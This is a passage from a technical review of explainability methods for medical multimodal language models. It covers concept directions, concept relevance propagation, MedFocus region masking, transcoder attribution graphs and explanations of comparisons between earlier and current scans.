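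With a fixed baseline, reversing *v* doesn't change the score, because *v* appears in both factors. A positive score for "enlarged heart" could mean that the film has more of the concept than the baseline and the concept supports the model's answer, or that the film has less of it and the concept weighs against the answer. The explanation should show both factors as well as their product. Scores for several concepts also don't add up to the model's output, so they can't be read as shares of the answer.

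The method becomes much simpler if the baseline is *a*′ = *a* − λ*v*, which removes an amount λ of the concept and nothing else. The formula then reduces to *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a*′), the change in output after an intervention on one direction. This intervention is much like patching only the part of an activation that a probe uses. This version is probably the most useful for a medical model, because a researcher can state exactly what changed.

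In the bar experiment, the new score was close to zero for colour and around plus or minus 50% for orientation. In a second test, with objects pasted onto random backgrounds, it also separated relevant from irrelevant concepts. But it needs many training examples. When Schrouff and colleagues reduced the number of examples per entry of the activation vector from 30 to 0.1, the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts fell from 45% to 15%. Thirty films and a layer with 2,560 entries give only about 0.01 examples per entry.

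They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a classifier would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. Accuracy was 69% without explanations, 65% with global explanations and 82% with both local and global ones. No group received local explanations alone, so the local part may account for the whole gain. Doctors most need help when a model is wrong, but on the 11 pictures that this model got wrong, the combined explanations raised accuracy only from 68% to 74%, which could be chance.

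### Concept relevance propagation

Researchers can also take the concepts from the model instead of defining them with examples. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) begins with a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. Ordinary heatmaps highlighted the eyes of three people of different ages but didn't show which features there the model had used. The paper's method, CRP, attributed one prediction to large irises and another to wrinkles.

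CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in which unit *j* in one layer passes its relevance *Rⱼ* to the units *i* below it in proportion to what each contributed:

*R*(*i* ← *j*) = (*zᵢⱼ* / *zⱼ*) *Rⱼ*,

where *zᵢⱼ* is the contribution of *i* to *j*, and *zⱼ* is the sum of all such contributions. CRP applies the same rule, but at a chosen layer it lets relevance through only for selected channels (the pattern detectors of a convolutional network) and sets the rest to zero.

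Suppose the score for "Yes" is 1.4, with 0.5 attributed to a channel for the heart's outline and 0.9 to a channel for thin metal lines. LRP produces one map in which both amounts fall on the heart. CRP produces a map for each channel, so the doctor can see that the metal lines contributed more than the outline.

This works only if someone knows what the channels stand for. Achtibat and colleagues search a dataset for the images in which a channel was most relevant to the output, and show only the relevant parts. Most earlier work picked the images with the highest activation. A channel can be very active on an image without affecting the answer, so choosing by relevance better shows how the model uses the channel.

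One experiment shows how a hospital could move between local and global explanations. A classifier had correctly labelled a photograph as a safe, but the heatmap highlighted a watermark across the middle. CRP identified the channels responsible, and their reference images showed white strokes in written characters. Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other images in which one of these channels, number 361, mattered. They found watermarked photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, but also images where the channel detected real features, such as puma whiskers and the threads of spider webs. When they switched off the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark region, the model became less confident but still recognised the safe. A developer who found a channel for surgical wires would also need to search other images and test the effect of switching channels off, because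 wires could be a shortcut for cardiomegaly but valid evidence of earlier surgery.

In a user study, people had to judge from an explanation whether a black border around the image had affected a classifier.

| Explanation | Noticed a real effect (%) | Correctly ruled out an effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

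Guessing would give 50% in both columns. The people who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but were the most confident, at about 77%. CRP worked best but got the lowest rating for clarity, so developers who followed users' preferences would have dropped it. However, the participants knew which artefact to look for, which a doctor often doesn't.

CRP has two problems when applied to a medical multimodal LLM. It treats each channel as a concept, although single units often respond to several unrelated things. It also depends on LRP, and the LRP maps that Xiong and colleagues tested on multimodal models did worse than randomly placed marks. A version built on sparse features might avoid the first problem but would still need a causal test for the second.

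### Relevance along a labelled direction

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, joined the labelled directions of TCAV to the maps of LRP. Their *global-to-local concept attribution* (glCA) has three steps. It learns a direction *v* for a concept such as "wheel", runs LRP backwards from the output to the layer where *v* was learned, and keeps only the relevance in that direction:

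*R*_concept = *R* · *v*.

LRP then propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels, producing a heatmap for one image and one named concept. Because the projection discards some relevance, the heatmap values no longer sum to the model's score. Comparing the relevance before and after the projection gives a rough measure of how much the concept mattered for that image, and sorting images by this measure shows which examples the direction covers.

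Motzkus and colleagues tested glCA on two object detectors with everyday photographs. Removing pixels in the order given by the maps lowered the detectors' scores faster than removing them at random, but this is a weak test. A more useful result was that a direction for "wheel" responded mainly to wheels of a similar size, seen from a similar angle and on similar vehicles. For TCAV's directions, the classifier's accuracy in the training step also poorly predicted whether the maps highlighted the concept. An accurate direction for "enlarged heart" could likewise respond only to bedside films, or only to large adults. In another test, features of surfboards, skis and stop signs contributed to the detection of people, much as wires might contribute to the detection of cardiomegaly.

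| Method | Source of the concept | Local result | Global result | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Labelled examples | Slope along the concept direction | Share of positive slopes | Photographs, diabetic retinopathy |
| Integrated conceptual sensitivity | Labelled examples | Movement times average slope | Average over cases | Synthetic images, photographs |
| CRP | The model's channels, which people name | One heatmap per channel | Images in which the channel mattered most | Photographs |
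| glCA | Labelled examples or outlines | One heatmap per named concept | Range of examples that the direction covers | Object detection in photographs |

The three methods designed to join local and global explanations were tested on everyday or synthetic images. The models were classifiers and object detectors, which don't take a referral note as input or generate text. The formulas can be applied to a language model, but these experiments don't show whether they would work on one.

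### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can build a model that has to use concepts, instead of searching for concepts in a finished model. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the diagnosis from that list alone.

Suppose a model that predicts heart failure outputs concept values of 0.9 for an enlarged heart, 0.2 for fluid in the lungs and 0.7 for fluid around them. The final layer multiplies these values by weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 and adds a constant of −2. The score is 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.7 − 2 = 0.8, which gives a 0.69 probability of heart failure. The weights are a global explanation because they apply to every patient, and the three contributions to this patient's score are a local one. If a radiologist sees no fluid around the lungs, she can set the third concept to zero, and the probability falls to 0.52.

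This explanation is exact only if the concept values mean what their names suggest. When developers train both stages together, the first can encode extra information in the exact concept values, which is called *leakage*. For example, the model might output 0.90 for an enlarged heart without surgical wires and 0.99 for one with them. Both values correctly indicate an enlarged heart, but the final layer can use the difference to recognise patients who have had heart surgery. The radiologist would see only a high score for an enlarged heart.

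Training the first stage separately on the concept labels removes the training pressure to send such signals, although they can still arise by accident. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the decimals that could carry them, but also discards uncertainty about borderline hearts. Neither measure helps if the first stage uses the wires to recognise an "enlarged heart", because the concept score itself then depends on the shortcut. Hou and colleagues present self-explaining models, including concept-based ones, as more faithful than explanations added after training. That is true of the final calculation in a bottleneck, but the step from pixels to concepts needs the same tests as any other network.

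Asking a multimodal LLM to list its findings before it answers doesn't create a bottleneck, because the image tokens and the note are still in the input when the model generates "Yes". Its answer therefore need not depend on the list. A stricter version would give only the list to a second run of the model and compare the two answers.

### MedFocus

MedFocus, which Xiong and colleagues propose alongside their benchmark MedGround-Bench, applies named concepts directly to medical multimodal LLMs. Its concepts are parts of the body rather than directions in activation space. The 11 regions in its vocabulary are the heart, the mediastinum, the upper mediastinum, and the left and right lungs, collarbones, hilar structures (where vessels and airways enter the lungs) and costophrenic angles (the lower outer corners of the lungs).

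To find these regions on a new film, MedFocus uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. It takes a normal film with known outlines and calculates how to move its brightness onto the patient's film:

minimise Σ *CᵢⱼTᵢⱼ* + λ₁ KL(*T*1 ‖ μ_ref) + λ₂ KL(*T*ᵀ1 ‖ μ_new).

*Tᵢⱼ* is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel *i* of the normal film to pixel *j* of the new one, and *Cᵢⱼ* is the squared distance between them. The other two terms penalise differences between the amounts moved and the brightness of each film, μ_ref and μ_new. Standard optimal transport requires an exact match. Xiong and colleagues relax this requirement because disease changes how much bright tissue there is, as an enlarged heart does.

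The rest is a series of masking experiments:

1. Choose the best-fitting reference from 16 normal films, and transfer each region's outline to the patient's film.
2. Refine the outline with MedSAM and draw a box around it.
3. Black out the box and recalculate the probability of each word in the model's original answer. Repeat this for all 11 regions and for four left-right pairs, such as both lungs together.
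4. Report the region or pair with the largest effect.

For region *c*, the effect is the summed drop in log-probability,

Δ = Σₜ max(0, log *p*(*yₜ* | original film) − log *p*(*yₜ* | film without *c*)).

The maximum excludes words that become more likely, so a region that counts against the answer gets no credit. If no word becomes more likely, exp(−Δ) is the fraction of the original probability that remains. MedFocus counts a region as relevant only if exp(−Δ) is below 0.75.

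For example, suppose a one-word answer has a probability of 0.80. If blacking out the heart gives Δ = 0.9, the ratio is 0.41 and the probability falls to 0.33, so the heart passes the threshold. Blacking out the left lung gives Δ = 0.2, a ratio of 0.82 and a probability of 0.65, which isn't a large enough drop to pass. If no region passes, MedFocus returns the whole image.

The threshold is much easier to pass when the answer is long. A Δ of 0.29 is enough, which a 100-word answer reaches with an average drop of 0.3% per word. Random increases can't cancel random decreases, because the maximum discards the increases. Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus failed to identify a region far less often when models reasoned step by step, and suggest that reasoning makes models engage more consistently with the anatomy. The longer answers alone could produce the same result. Comparing each answer's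 drop with the drop for a random box of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

The sum does have an advantage for long answers, because the program can show what each word contributes to it. In one example of step-by-step reasoning, the early words depended on the lungs and the later, more specific ones on the heart.

### How well MedFocus works

Xiong and colleagues compared the reported regions with radiologists' boxes in cases where editing the boxed area had changed the model's answer. The figures are percentages averaged over six models that answered directly.

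| Dataset | IoU, MedFocus | IoU, best other method | Precision, MedFocus | Precision, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 54.28 | 39.24 | 64.65 | 60.25 |
| VinDr-CXR | 14.86 | 13.62 | 16.00 | 22.13 |
| PadChest-GR | 33.02 | 22.73 | 41.05 | 44.03 |

MedFocus has the highest overlap (IoU) on all three datasets. On ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, however, the next-best method is gradient-weighted attention, which marks almost the entire film. On VinDr-CXR, where the findings are small, MedFocus leads by only 1.24 points. Occlusion has better precision than MedFocus on VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR, so what it marks is more likely to lie inside the radiologist's box. MedFocus can't mark anything smaller than its regions, so for a small nodule it can at best return a lung or one of the small structures nearby.

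MedFocus's result on ImaGenome may be partly due to its vocabulary. The 11 regions and the 16 reference films come from ImaGenome, and Xiong and colleagues count ImaGenome's annotations by the same regions. MedFocus therefore chooses from a short list of boxes that resemble the correct answers, while the heatmap methods have no such list. MedFocus leads by 15.0 points on ImaGenome and by 10.3 on PadChest-GR, whose boxes don't come from this vocabulary, so the vocabulary probably helps but can't explain the whole advantage. The smaller lead on VinDr-CXR doesn't show how much the vocabulary helps, since small findings would be hard for this method in any dataset. A fairer comparison would give the other methods the same list, by averaging each heatmap's scores within each of the 11 regions and reporting the region with the highest average.

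Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the effect came from damaging the image in general. The original answer's probability averaged 0.22 after they blacked out the selected region, compared with 0.57 after they blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere. The test somewhat favours MedFocus, because the selected region had the largest effect of 15 attempts and the control had only one attempt, but the difference is still large. The control result also shows that blacking out the wrong region can do considerable damage.

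The evidence for the heart is more limited. On the 35 ImaGenome samples whose boxes covered the heart, MedFocus had an IoU of 45.4, compared with 39.1 for occlusion. The box around the left lung also contains part of the heart, so masking "both lungs" hides much of the heart's outline. An explanation that attributes an answer about cardiomegaly to the lungs could therefore reflect the masking of the heart.

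### From one patient to many

MedFocus is a local method because it explains one answer at a time, but Xiong and colleagues also counted how often it selected each region. On ImaGenome with direct answers, its selections included the left lung in 75% of cases, the right lung in 74% and the heart in 3%, so at least about half included both lungs. These percentages reflect the benchmark as much as the models, since most of the benchmark's questions concern the lungs. The counts also combine six models and include only cases that passed the benchmark's filters.

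A more informative summary would come from asking one model the same question about cardiomegaly for several hundred unselected patients. It might show that the heart had the largest effect in 60% of answers, that another region did in 25%, and that no region passed the threshold in 15%. That would be a global explanation, because it describes what the model relies on across many inputs. Developers could compare the results between hospitals, or between men and women, and check the answers where another region had the largest effect for shortcuts.

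Averaging Δ itself would be less useful, because a mean of 0.9 could come from a moderate effect in every patient, or from an effect of 1.8 in half of them and none in the rest. No average would show which features inside the box the model used. If the model relied on surgical wires in every patient, the summary would still list the heart every time, and that consistency would be misleading.

### What a vocabulary leaves out

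Methods with a fixed vocabulary can only use the concepts or regions on their list. Participants in the zebra study wondered whether scores near zero for all concepts meant that the model detected no zebra or that the list lacked the right concept. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their regions don't suit small nodules, disease spread across both lungs, or an enlarged heart judged by its width relative to the chest. Comparing those widths requires the edges of both the heart and the rib cage, and no region or pair of regions on the list contains only those edges.

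Each added concept needs its own data, either reliable outlines for a region or labelled examples for a direction. The more concepts a researcher tests, the more will look important by chance. Related concepts also have overlapping directions, so a score for "enlarged heart" may include some of the effect of fluid in the lungs. Doctors could help choose a short list of concepts for each question, including both the findings that ought to matter and likely shortcuts such as wires, pacemakers and markers on the film.

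MedFocus masks parts of the film but not the text, which is its most obvious omission for a multimodal model. In the running case, the probability of "Yes" was 0.80 with the film and the note, and 0.70 with the note alone. Even if blacking out the heart removed everything useful in the film, the ratio of the masked to the original probability would be 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. MedFocus would therefore find no relevant region and return the whole image.

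Treating the note as a twelfth region wouldn't be enough, because removing it alone gives a probability of 0.60 and a ratio of exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. Removing the film and the note together lowers the probability to 0.10, a ratio of 0.125. Neither input passes alone because the model can use either one in place of the other. MedFocus already masks left and right regions together in case the model relies on both. A vocabulary for the patient with the referral note would need a pair that combines the heart on the film with the words "heart failure".

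## Tracing one answer through features defined for the whole model

An *attribution graph* is meant to show how the film and the note combine inside the model to produce an answer, which a list of regions or concepts can't show. Its nodes are the input tokens, the sparse features active on one input, and the likely output words. Its edges estimate how much each node contributes to the next. The features come from a dictionary that researchers train once on many inputs, so a feature keeps the same number and name for every patient, but the edges are calculated anew for each patient. Concept relevance propagation also follows selected units through a network, but it uses the model's own channels instead of a learned dictionary.

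Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the usual version of the method at Anthropic and tested it on text prompts.

### Transcoders

In each layer of a transformer, an attention step is followed by a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which is the input to the next layer.

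Whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, a *transcoder* takes the MLP's input *x* and predicts the MLP's output:

*a* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc) and then *W*_dec *a* + *b*_dec ≈ MLP(*x*).

Each feature has an encoder vector *e*, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector *d*, which the feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The features replace a step of the computation, so a researcher can follow them from one layer to the next.

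A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. This shortens paths through the graphs, because one feature can replace a chain of nearly identical features. On one text prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

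### Building the graph

1. Train transcoders for all the MLPs on many inputs. This is the global step, and researchers do it only once.
2. Substitute the transcoders for the MLPs. The result is the *replacement model*.
3. Run the original model on the patient's film, note and question. Wherever a transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, add the difference back as an *error node*. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the original output for this input.
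4. Freeze the attention weights, and the factors by which each layer normalises its input, at their values from that run. Attention then becomes a fixed weighted sum and normalisation a division by a constant, so doubling a feature's activation doubles what it passes directly to a later feature.
5. Calculate the edge from each source feature *s* to each later feature *t*:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *aₛ* (*dₛ*ᵀ *J* *eₜ*),

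where *aₛ* is the activation of *s*, and the matrix *J* describes how the frozen layers carry a change from the position of *s* to that of *t*.

6. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer.

Apart from any constant term, the edges into a feature add up to the value that determines its activation.

### From a patch of the heart to "Yes"

Suppose MedGemma had a transcoder feature that researchers had named "large heart outline". For the patient with the heart failure note, "Yes" scores 1.4 higher than "No". The path has three nodes: an image token from the border of the heart, the outline feature at the last position before the answer, and the word "Yes" (measured by its lead over "No"). The numbers are invented, and the vectors have only two entries.

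1. The image token supplies the vector (4, 2). The frozen attention weight on it is 0.5, so (2, 1) arrives at the last position. Normalisation divides this by 2, which leaves (1, 0.5).
2. The feature's encoder vector is (2, 2), so the edge from the token to the feature is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.
3. The words "heart failure" contribute another 0.8 and an error node 0.2. The feature's activation is therefore 4.
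4. The feature's decoder vector is (0.1, 0.2), and the direction that raises "Yes" above "No" is (1, 0.5). Their product is 0.2, so the edge from the feature to the answer is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Of that 0.8, the heart token contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The remaining 0.6 of the 1.4 bypasses the feature, with 0.5 coming directly from the note and 0.1 from an error node. Across all paths, the film contributes 0.6 (43%), the note 0.66 (47%) and errors 0.14 (10%). On a real film, dozens of tokens would cover the heart, and a researcher would group them into one node.

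In another patient, the same feature could also have an activation of 4, but with 3 from the note and only 0.8 from the film. A list of active features would look identical for the two patients, but the edges show that the second patient's "large heart outline" came mostly from the referral.

The graph also predicts that setting the feature to zero will reduce the lead of "Yes" from 1.4 to 0.6. If the lead in the original model falls only to 1.3, the graph is wrong about this feature's effect, perhaps because other parts of the model compensate for its loss.

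For pruning, the program takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If *P* is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

*P* + *P*² + *P*³ + … = (*I* − *P*)⁻¹ − *I*.

The heart token's influence is (3/4) × (0.8/1.4) = 0.43, the same 43% as before. Pruning can hide a good deal of the input to a graph's important nodes. The completeness score measures how much of this input the graph accounts for. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for a text prompt, cutting the nodes from 236 to 55 lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.70.

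### How well the graphs predict interventions

The corrected replacement model always matches the original output but may reach it in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. For pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the earlier one off. One layer after a change, the original and replacement models responded in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

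In tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prediction was confirmed and another partly failed. To calculate 36 + 59, the model used one set of features for the final digits and another for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the size features mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The new final digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

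These tests favour the graphs in two ways. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions, so the tests couldn't reveal effects that depend on changes in attention. In the case studies, they also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

### From one graph to many

Part of every edge is the same for all patients, because the link between two features along the direct route through the residual stream depends only on the decoder vector of one and the encoder vector of the other. A researcher could in principle use these fixed links to draw one map of the whole model.

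Ameisen and colleagues found such maps hard to read. With millions of features, many pairs have strong links by accident even though they are never active on the same input. Weighting each link by how often its two features are active together removed many meaningless links, but it also strengthened some tiny ones and handled inhibition poorly. The map became much clearer when they restricted it to features active in two-digit addition.

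A question about one finding, such as "Is there cardiomegaly?", is also a narrow task, so researchers could build graphs for several hundred films with that question and average the edges into the outline feature. If the note contributed 20% of that feature's input on average but 75% for one patient, the global average would help researchers identify that case as unusual.

### Circuits in a vision-language model

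Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, MedGemma's base model, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained per-layer transcoders on 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors. The graphs also had to account for Gemma 3's unusual attention pattern, which lets image tokens attend to later image tokens as well as earlier ones.

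Transcoders trained on data that included images explained more of the variance than those trained only on text. But Yang and colleagues evaluated each version on the kind of data it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how badly a text-only transcoder would do on images. They don't report how often the uncorrected replacement model gives the same answer as Gemma.

They traced four main examples:

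- For a picture of Mars, general planet features led to narrower ones and then to a feature that combined the planet's appearance with the word "Mars". Planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture showed neither.
- For a sea otter, the graph included a feature for sea lions and another for the Pacific coast where sea otters live.
- For a picture of the sum 1 + 2, it included features for numerals and for groups of three objects.
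- For a hand with six fingers, the model answered "5". The graph linked the image to a feature for the appearance of a hand together with the number five, and from there to the answer. It contained no feature for six.

The last example is the closest to a medical error, because the model gave the typical answer instead of the one shown in the picture. Yang and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder represented the extra finger too weakly or that the language model ignored it. The graph can't distinguish these explanations, but a probe trained to predict the number of fingers from the encoder's output could.

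The abstract describes the circuits as causal and controllable, but the paper describes only one intervention in detail. Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars, and activated features they had found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the answer changed to Earth. This result supports the Mars circuit, at least within the replacement model, where they ran their interventions. They judged the results by inspection and describe no control with unrelated features of the same strength. The paper reports no intervention that tests its account of the six fingers.

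### Tracing hallucinations

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders with 40,960 features on every layer of the same Gemma model. They used 500 million tokens, 200 million from text alone and 300 million from images with captions or questions. On average, the transcoders left 4.9% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, which means a typical error of about 22% of the output's usual variation at each of the 34 layers.

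For a word in a caption, Damianos and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by its effect on the word's score and added up the results for each image patch. They then removed the ten patches with the highest totals. In their examples, this lowered the word's probability more than removing the patches chosen with sparse autoencoders. They illustrate the difference with individual pictures and give no averages, although they call the effects stronger and more stable in the abstract.

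As a control, they paired unrelated photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect on the answer. They interpret this as evidence that the transcoders respond specifically to visual information. But if the answer doesn't depend on the photograph, removing ten random patches would have almost no effect either. The graphs are better evidence, because they showed very few connections between the photograph and the answer.

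All these interventions removed parts of the image. They can confirm that a patch mattered to a word, but they don't test the features between the patch and the word, which appear in a graph but not in a heatmap.

Damianos and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph can help detect hallucinations. They used 150 answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated, and described each graph by five numbers, such as the average distance between connected tokens. A classifier based on these numbers had an AUC of 0.68. A random baseline scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.50, which suggests how noisy such a small sample is. The average token distance was 69.6 for correct answers and 64.5 for hallucinated ones. Longer prompts or answers put more tokens between the image and the last words, so differences in length could explain some of this gap. The classifier is much too weak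 to warn a doctor about an individual answer.

### What a medical version would need

Nobody seems to have published an attribution graph for a medical multimodal LLM. The closest work is *CXR-LanIC* (2025), which applies transcoders to a chest X-ray classifier. Its transcoders predict the classifier's internal activations from CLIP's image features combined with text features from the radiology report. They therefore don't trace an answer through successive layers, and some of the patterns they find could come from the report's wording.

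Researchers wouldn't have to retrain MedGemma itself to make a graph, but they would probably have to retrain the transcoders. McDougall and colleagues provide per-layer transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, trained on text. They made the versions for chat models by fine-tuning the ones for the base models, and the same approach could work for MedGemma:

1. Start from the Gemma 3 transcoders and fine-tune them on MedGemma's activations for films, notes, questions and reports together.
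2. Substitute them for MedGemma's MLPs, without error correction, and count how many answers change on films from other hospitals.
3. Find the films and texts that activate each important feature, and name the features again.
4. Test the names and edges by changing features in the original MedGemma.

Many research groups could train per-layer transcoders for a model of this size. Damianos and colleagues needed about seven hours per layer on one A100 processor, or roughly 240 hours for the whole model. Cross-layer transcoders are harder to train because every pair of an earlier and a later layer needs its own decoder. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. The largest run in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) used a text model with 1 billion parameters and took 17 hours on eight H100s. That model's 16 layers require 136 decoders, including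 one within each layer, while MedGemma's 34 layers would require 595.

Even then, the graph would begin at the image tokens, after the vision encoder has mixed information between patches. Yang and colleagues used attention rollout within the encoder to map which part of the picture each token represented, but the maps sometimes failed to mark the relevant region. In the running example, a safer test would be to edit the heart in the film and check whether the edge from the image tokens to the outline feature shrinks.

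### What frozen attention hides

A graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for the answer "B" led back to features on the option labelled B, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step happened when the model computed where to attend. Many medical benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, so graphs for those answers could leave out the same step.

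In the running case, frozen attention could also distort the split between film and note. Suppose the attention weight on the heart token is 0.5 because the note mentions heart failure, and would otherwise be 0.1. Without the note, the edge from the token to the outline feature would be 0.6 instead of 3, but the graph attributes the whole 3 to the film. Running the model again without the note and comparing the two graphs would reveal the note's effect on attention. It would also show whether the film and the note overlap, which a single graph can't show because its edges add up.

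Graphs normally leave out inactive features too. If the model misses an effusion, the most important fact may be that the effusion feature stayed at zero, perhaps because another feature suppressed it. A researcher can look for relevant inactive features by comparing the graph with one for a similar film on which the model reports an effusion.

### How much the error nodes carry

Error nodes keep the replacement model's output correct, but nobody can interpret them, and they have no incoming edges to trace. The *replacement score* is the share of total influence on the answer that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes. It was 0.90 in the invented example. On one real text prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones, so almost two thirds of the influence in the per-layer graph started at error nodes. Both Gemma studies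 used per-layer transcoders, and neither reports this score.

Errors are likely to be worst on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't find out why the model refused. A rare disease or an unfamiliar implant might also fill a medical graph with error nodes. A hospital could set the software to hide graphs with replacement scores below a minimum, but someone would first have to test which minimum separates reliable graphs from unreliable ones.

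### Long reports and human labels

Each graph explains one output token, so "sea otter", which Gemma writes as two tokens, needed two graphs. Yang and colleagues took 20 minutes on an H100 to build one graph for a simple question. At that rate, graphing every token of a 100-token report would take about 33 hours. As with heatmaps, it makes more sense to trace only the first word that states each finding, because the graph for a later word may mostly lead back to words already in the report.

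Interpreting the features takes even longer. For a graph with about 1,000 features, Yang and colleagues needed 20 processor hours to collect the inputs that activated them. Much of this work can be reused because the features are the same for every patient. But human experts still had to name the features and group them into circuits, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

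They also made features easier to name by running small sets of related pictures, such as 30 of sea otters. But any feature can look like a sea otter feature if all the pictures show sea otters. Someone naming the outline feature should therefore include normal hearts, films with surgical wires and notes that mention heart failure.

Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several addition features when they judged them from ordinary examples, and found the errors only because they could check every two-digit sum. No such complete list exists for hearts, so labels for heart features can't be checked the same way. The researchers also tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

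Some of the difficulty is that features can be too broad or too narrow. Damianos and colleagues found that only 4 of 40,960 features were active on a single kind of token, while 45 were active on all 2,413 in their sample. A good heart feature should respond to both "heart" and "cardiac", but a feature that responds to everything can't have a useful clinical name. As an example of narrow features, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. "Large heart outline" might likewise be split into a dozen features for different views and body sizes, which someone would have to group by hand.

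Two radiologists could label the same graph independently, without seeing the model's answer, and then predict how changing each group of features would alter that answer. Their agreement would show how subjective the labels are, and the accuracy of their predictions would show whether the labels are useful.

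## Earlier scans, volumes, missing data and differences between hospitals

A doctor who asks about a patient's heart often has an earlier film and wants to know whether the heart is larger than it was last month. The answer depends on both images and sometimes on the earlier report. A heatmap over today's film can mark the heart, but it can't show that the model compared the two films.

### Explaining a comparison

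The four-run calculation for modality shares also works for two films. Suppose the model gives the answer "larger" a probability of 0.20 with neither film, 0.20 with only the earlier one, 0.40 with only today's and 0.90 with both. Today's film alone raises the probability because a big heart makes growth more likely. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.50. A real comparison should produce a clearly positive interaction, because neither film answers the question alone. An interaction near zero suggests that the model inferred the change from today's film without comparing the two.

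*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes how models learn to guess whether a finding has changed. Radiologists write "unchanged" after comparing a scan with an earlier one, but a model trained on their reports without the earlier scans learns to write the word anyway. A heatmap for "unchanged" would then highlight part of the current image, even though the model made no comparison.

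Reversing the order of the films is a simple test of whether a model relies on the course of disease it expects. In *CheXthought* (2026), MedGemma 1.5 described the course correctly in 59% of cases with the films in the right order and in 24% with the order reversed. A model that gives the same account in both orders will usually be right in only one, so the drop suggests that MedGemma often relies on the expected course. The accuracy of the paper's own model fell only from 95% to 87%.

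*See-in-Pairs* (2025) shows occlusion maps for a model that compares a patient's image with a healthy person's. When a model compares two images, a grey square on only one of them adds a difference that the model may report as a change. Covering the same region on both images avoids this. If the answer then goes from "larger" to "unchanged", the model probably used that region in its comparison.

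Integrated gradients can use the earlier scan as the baseline. *Brain-PACE* (Maddox, Newman and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that estimates the time between two brain MRI scans. Because the method multiplies by the change from the baseline, voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that didn't change between the scans score zero. This works badly for the answer "stable", because the map leaves blank the unchanged region that justifies the answer. The method also requires precise alignment. *Brain-PACE* aligns every brain to a standard template, but a patient's posture and breathing differ between two chest films, and every shifted rib would look like a change. For this reason, *Difference Visual Question Answering in Medical Imaging Based on Multimodal Large Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues) compares detected anatomical regions instead of pixels.

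Maddox and colleagues also averaged the maps of many patients into a global map. They took absolute values only after averaging, so a region that raised the estimate in half of the patients and lowered it by the same amount in the other half would average to zero.

In *Orchestrating explainable artificial intelligence for multimodal and longitudinal data in medical imaging* (2024), Pahud de Mortanges, Luo and colleagues proposed a better display, the "delta saliency map". Colour would show whether a region got worse, improved or stayed stable, and opacity would show how much it mattered to the answer, so the map could show that a stable region was important. They did not build it, and only one of the 15 explanation libraries they reviewed accepted longitudinal data at the end of 2023.

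### MEDIC-AD's difference tokens

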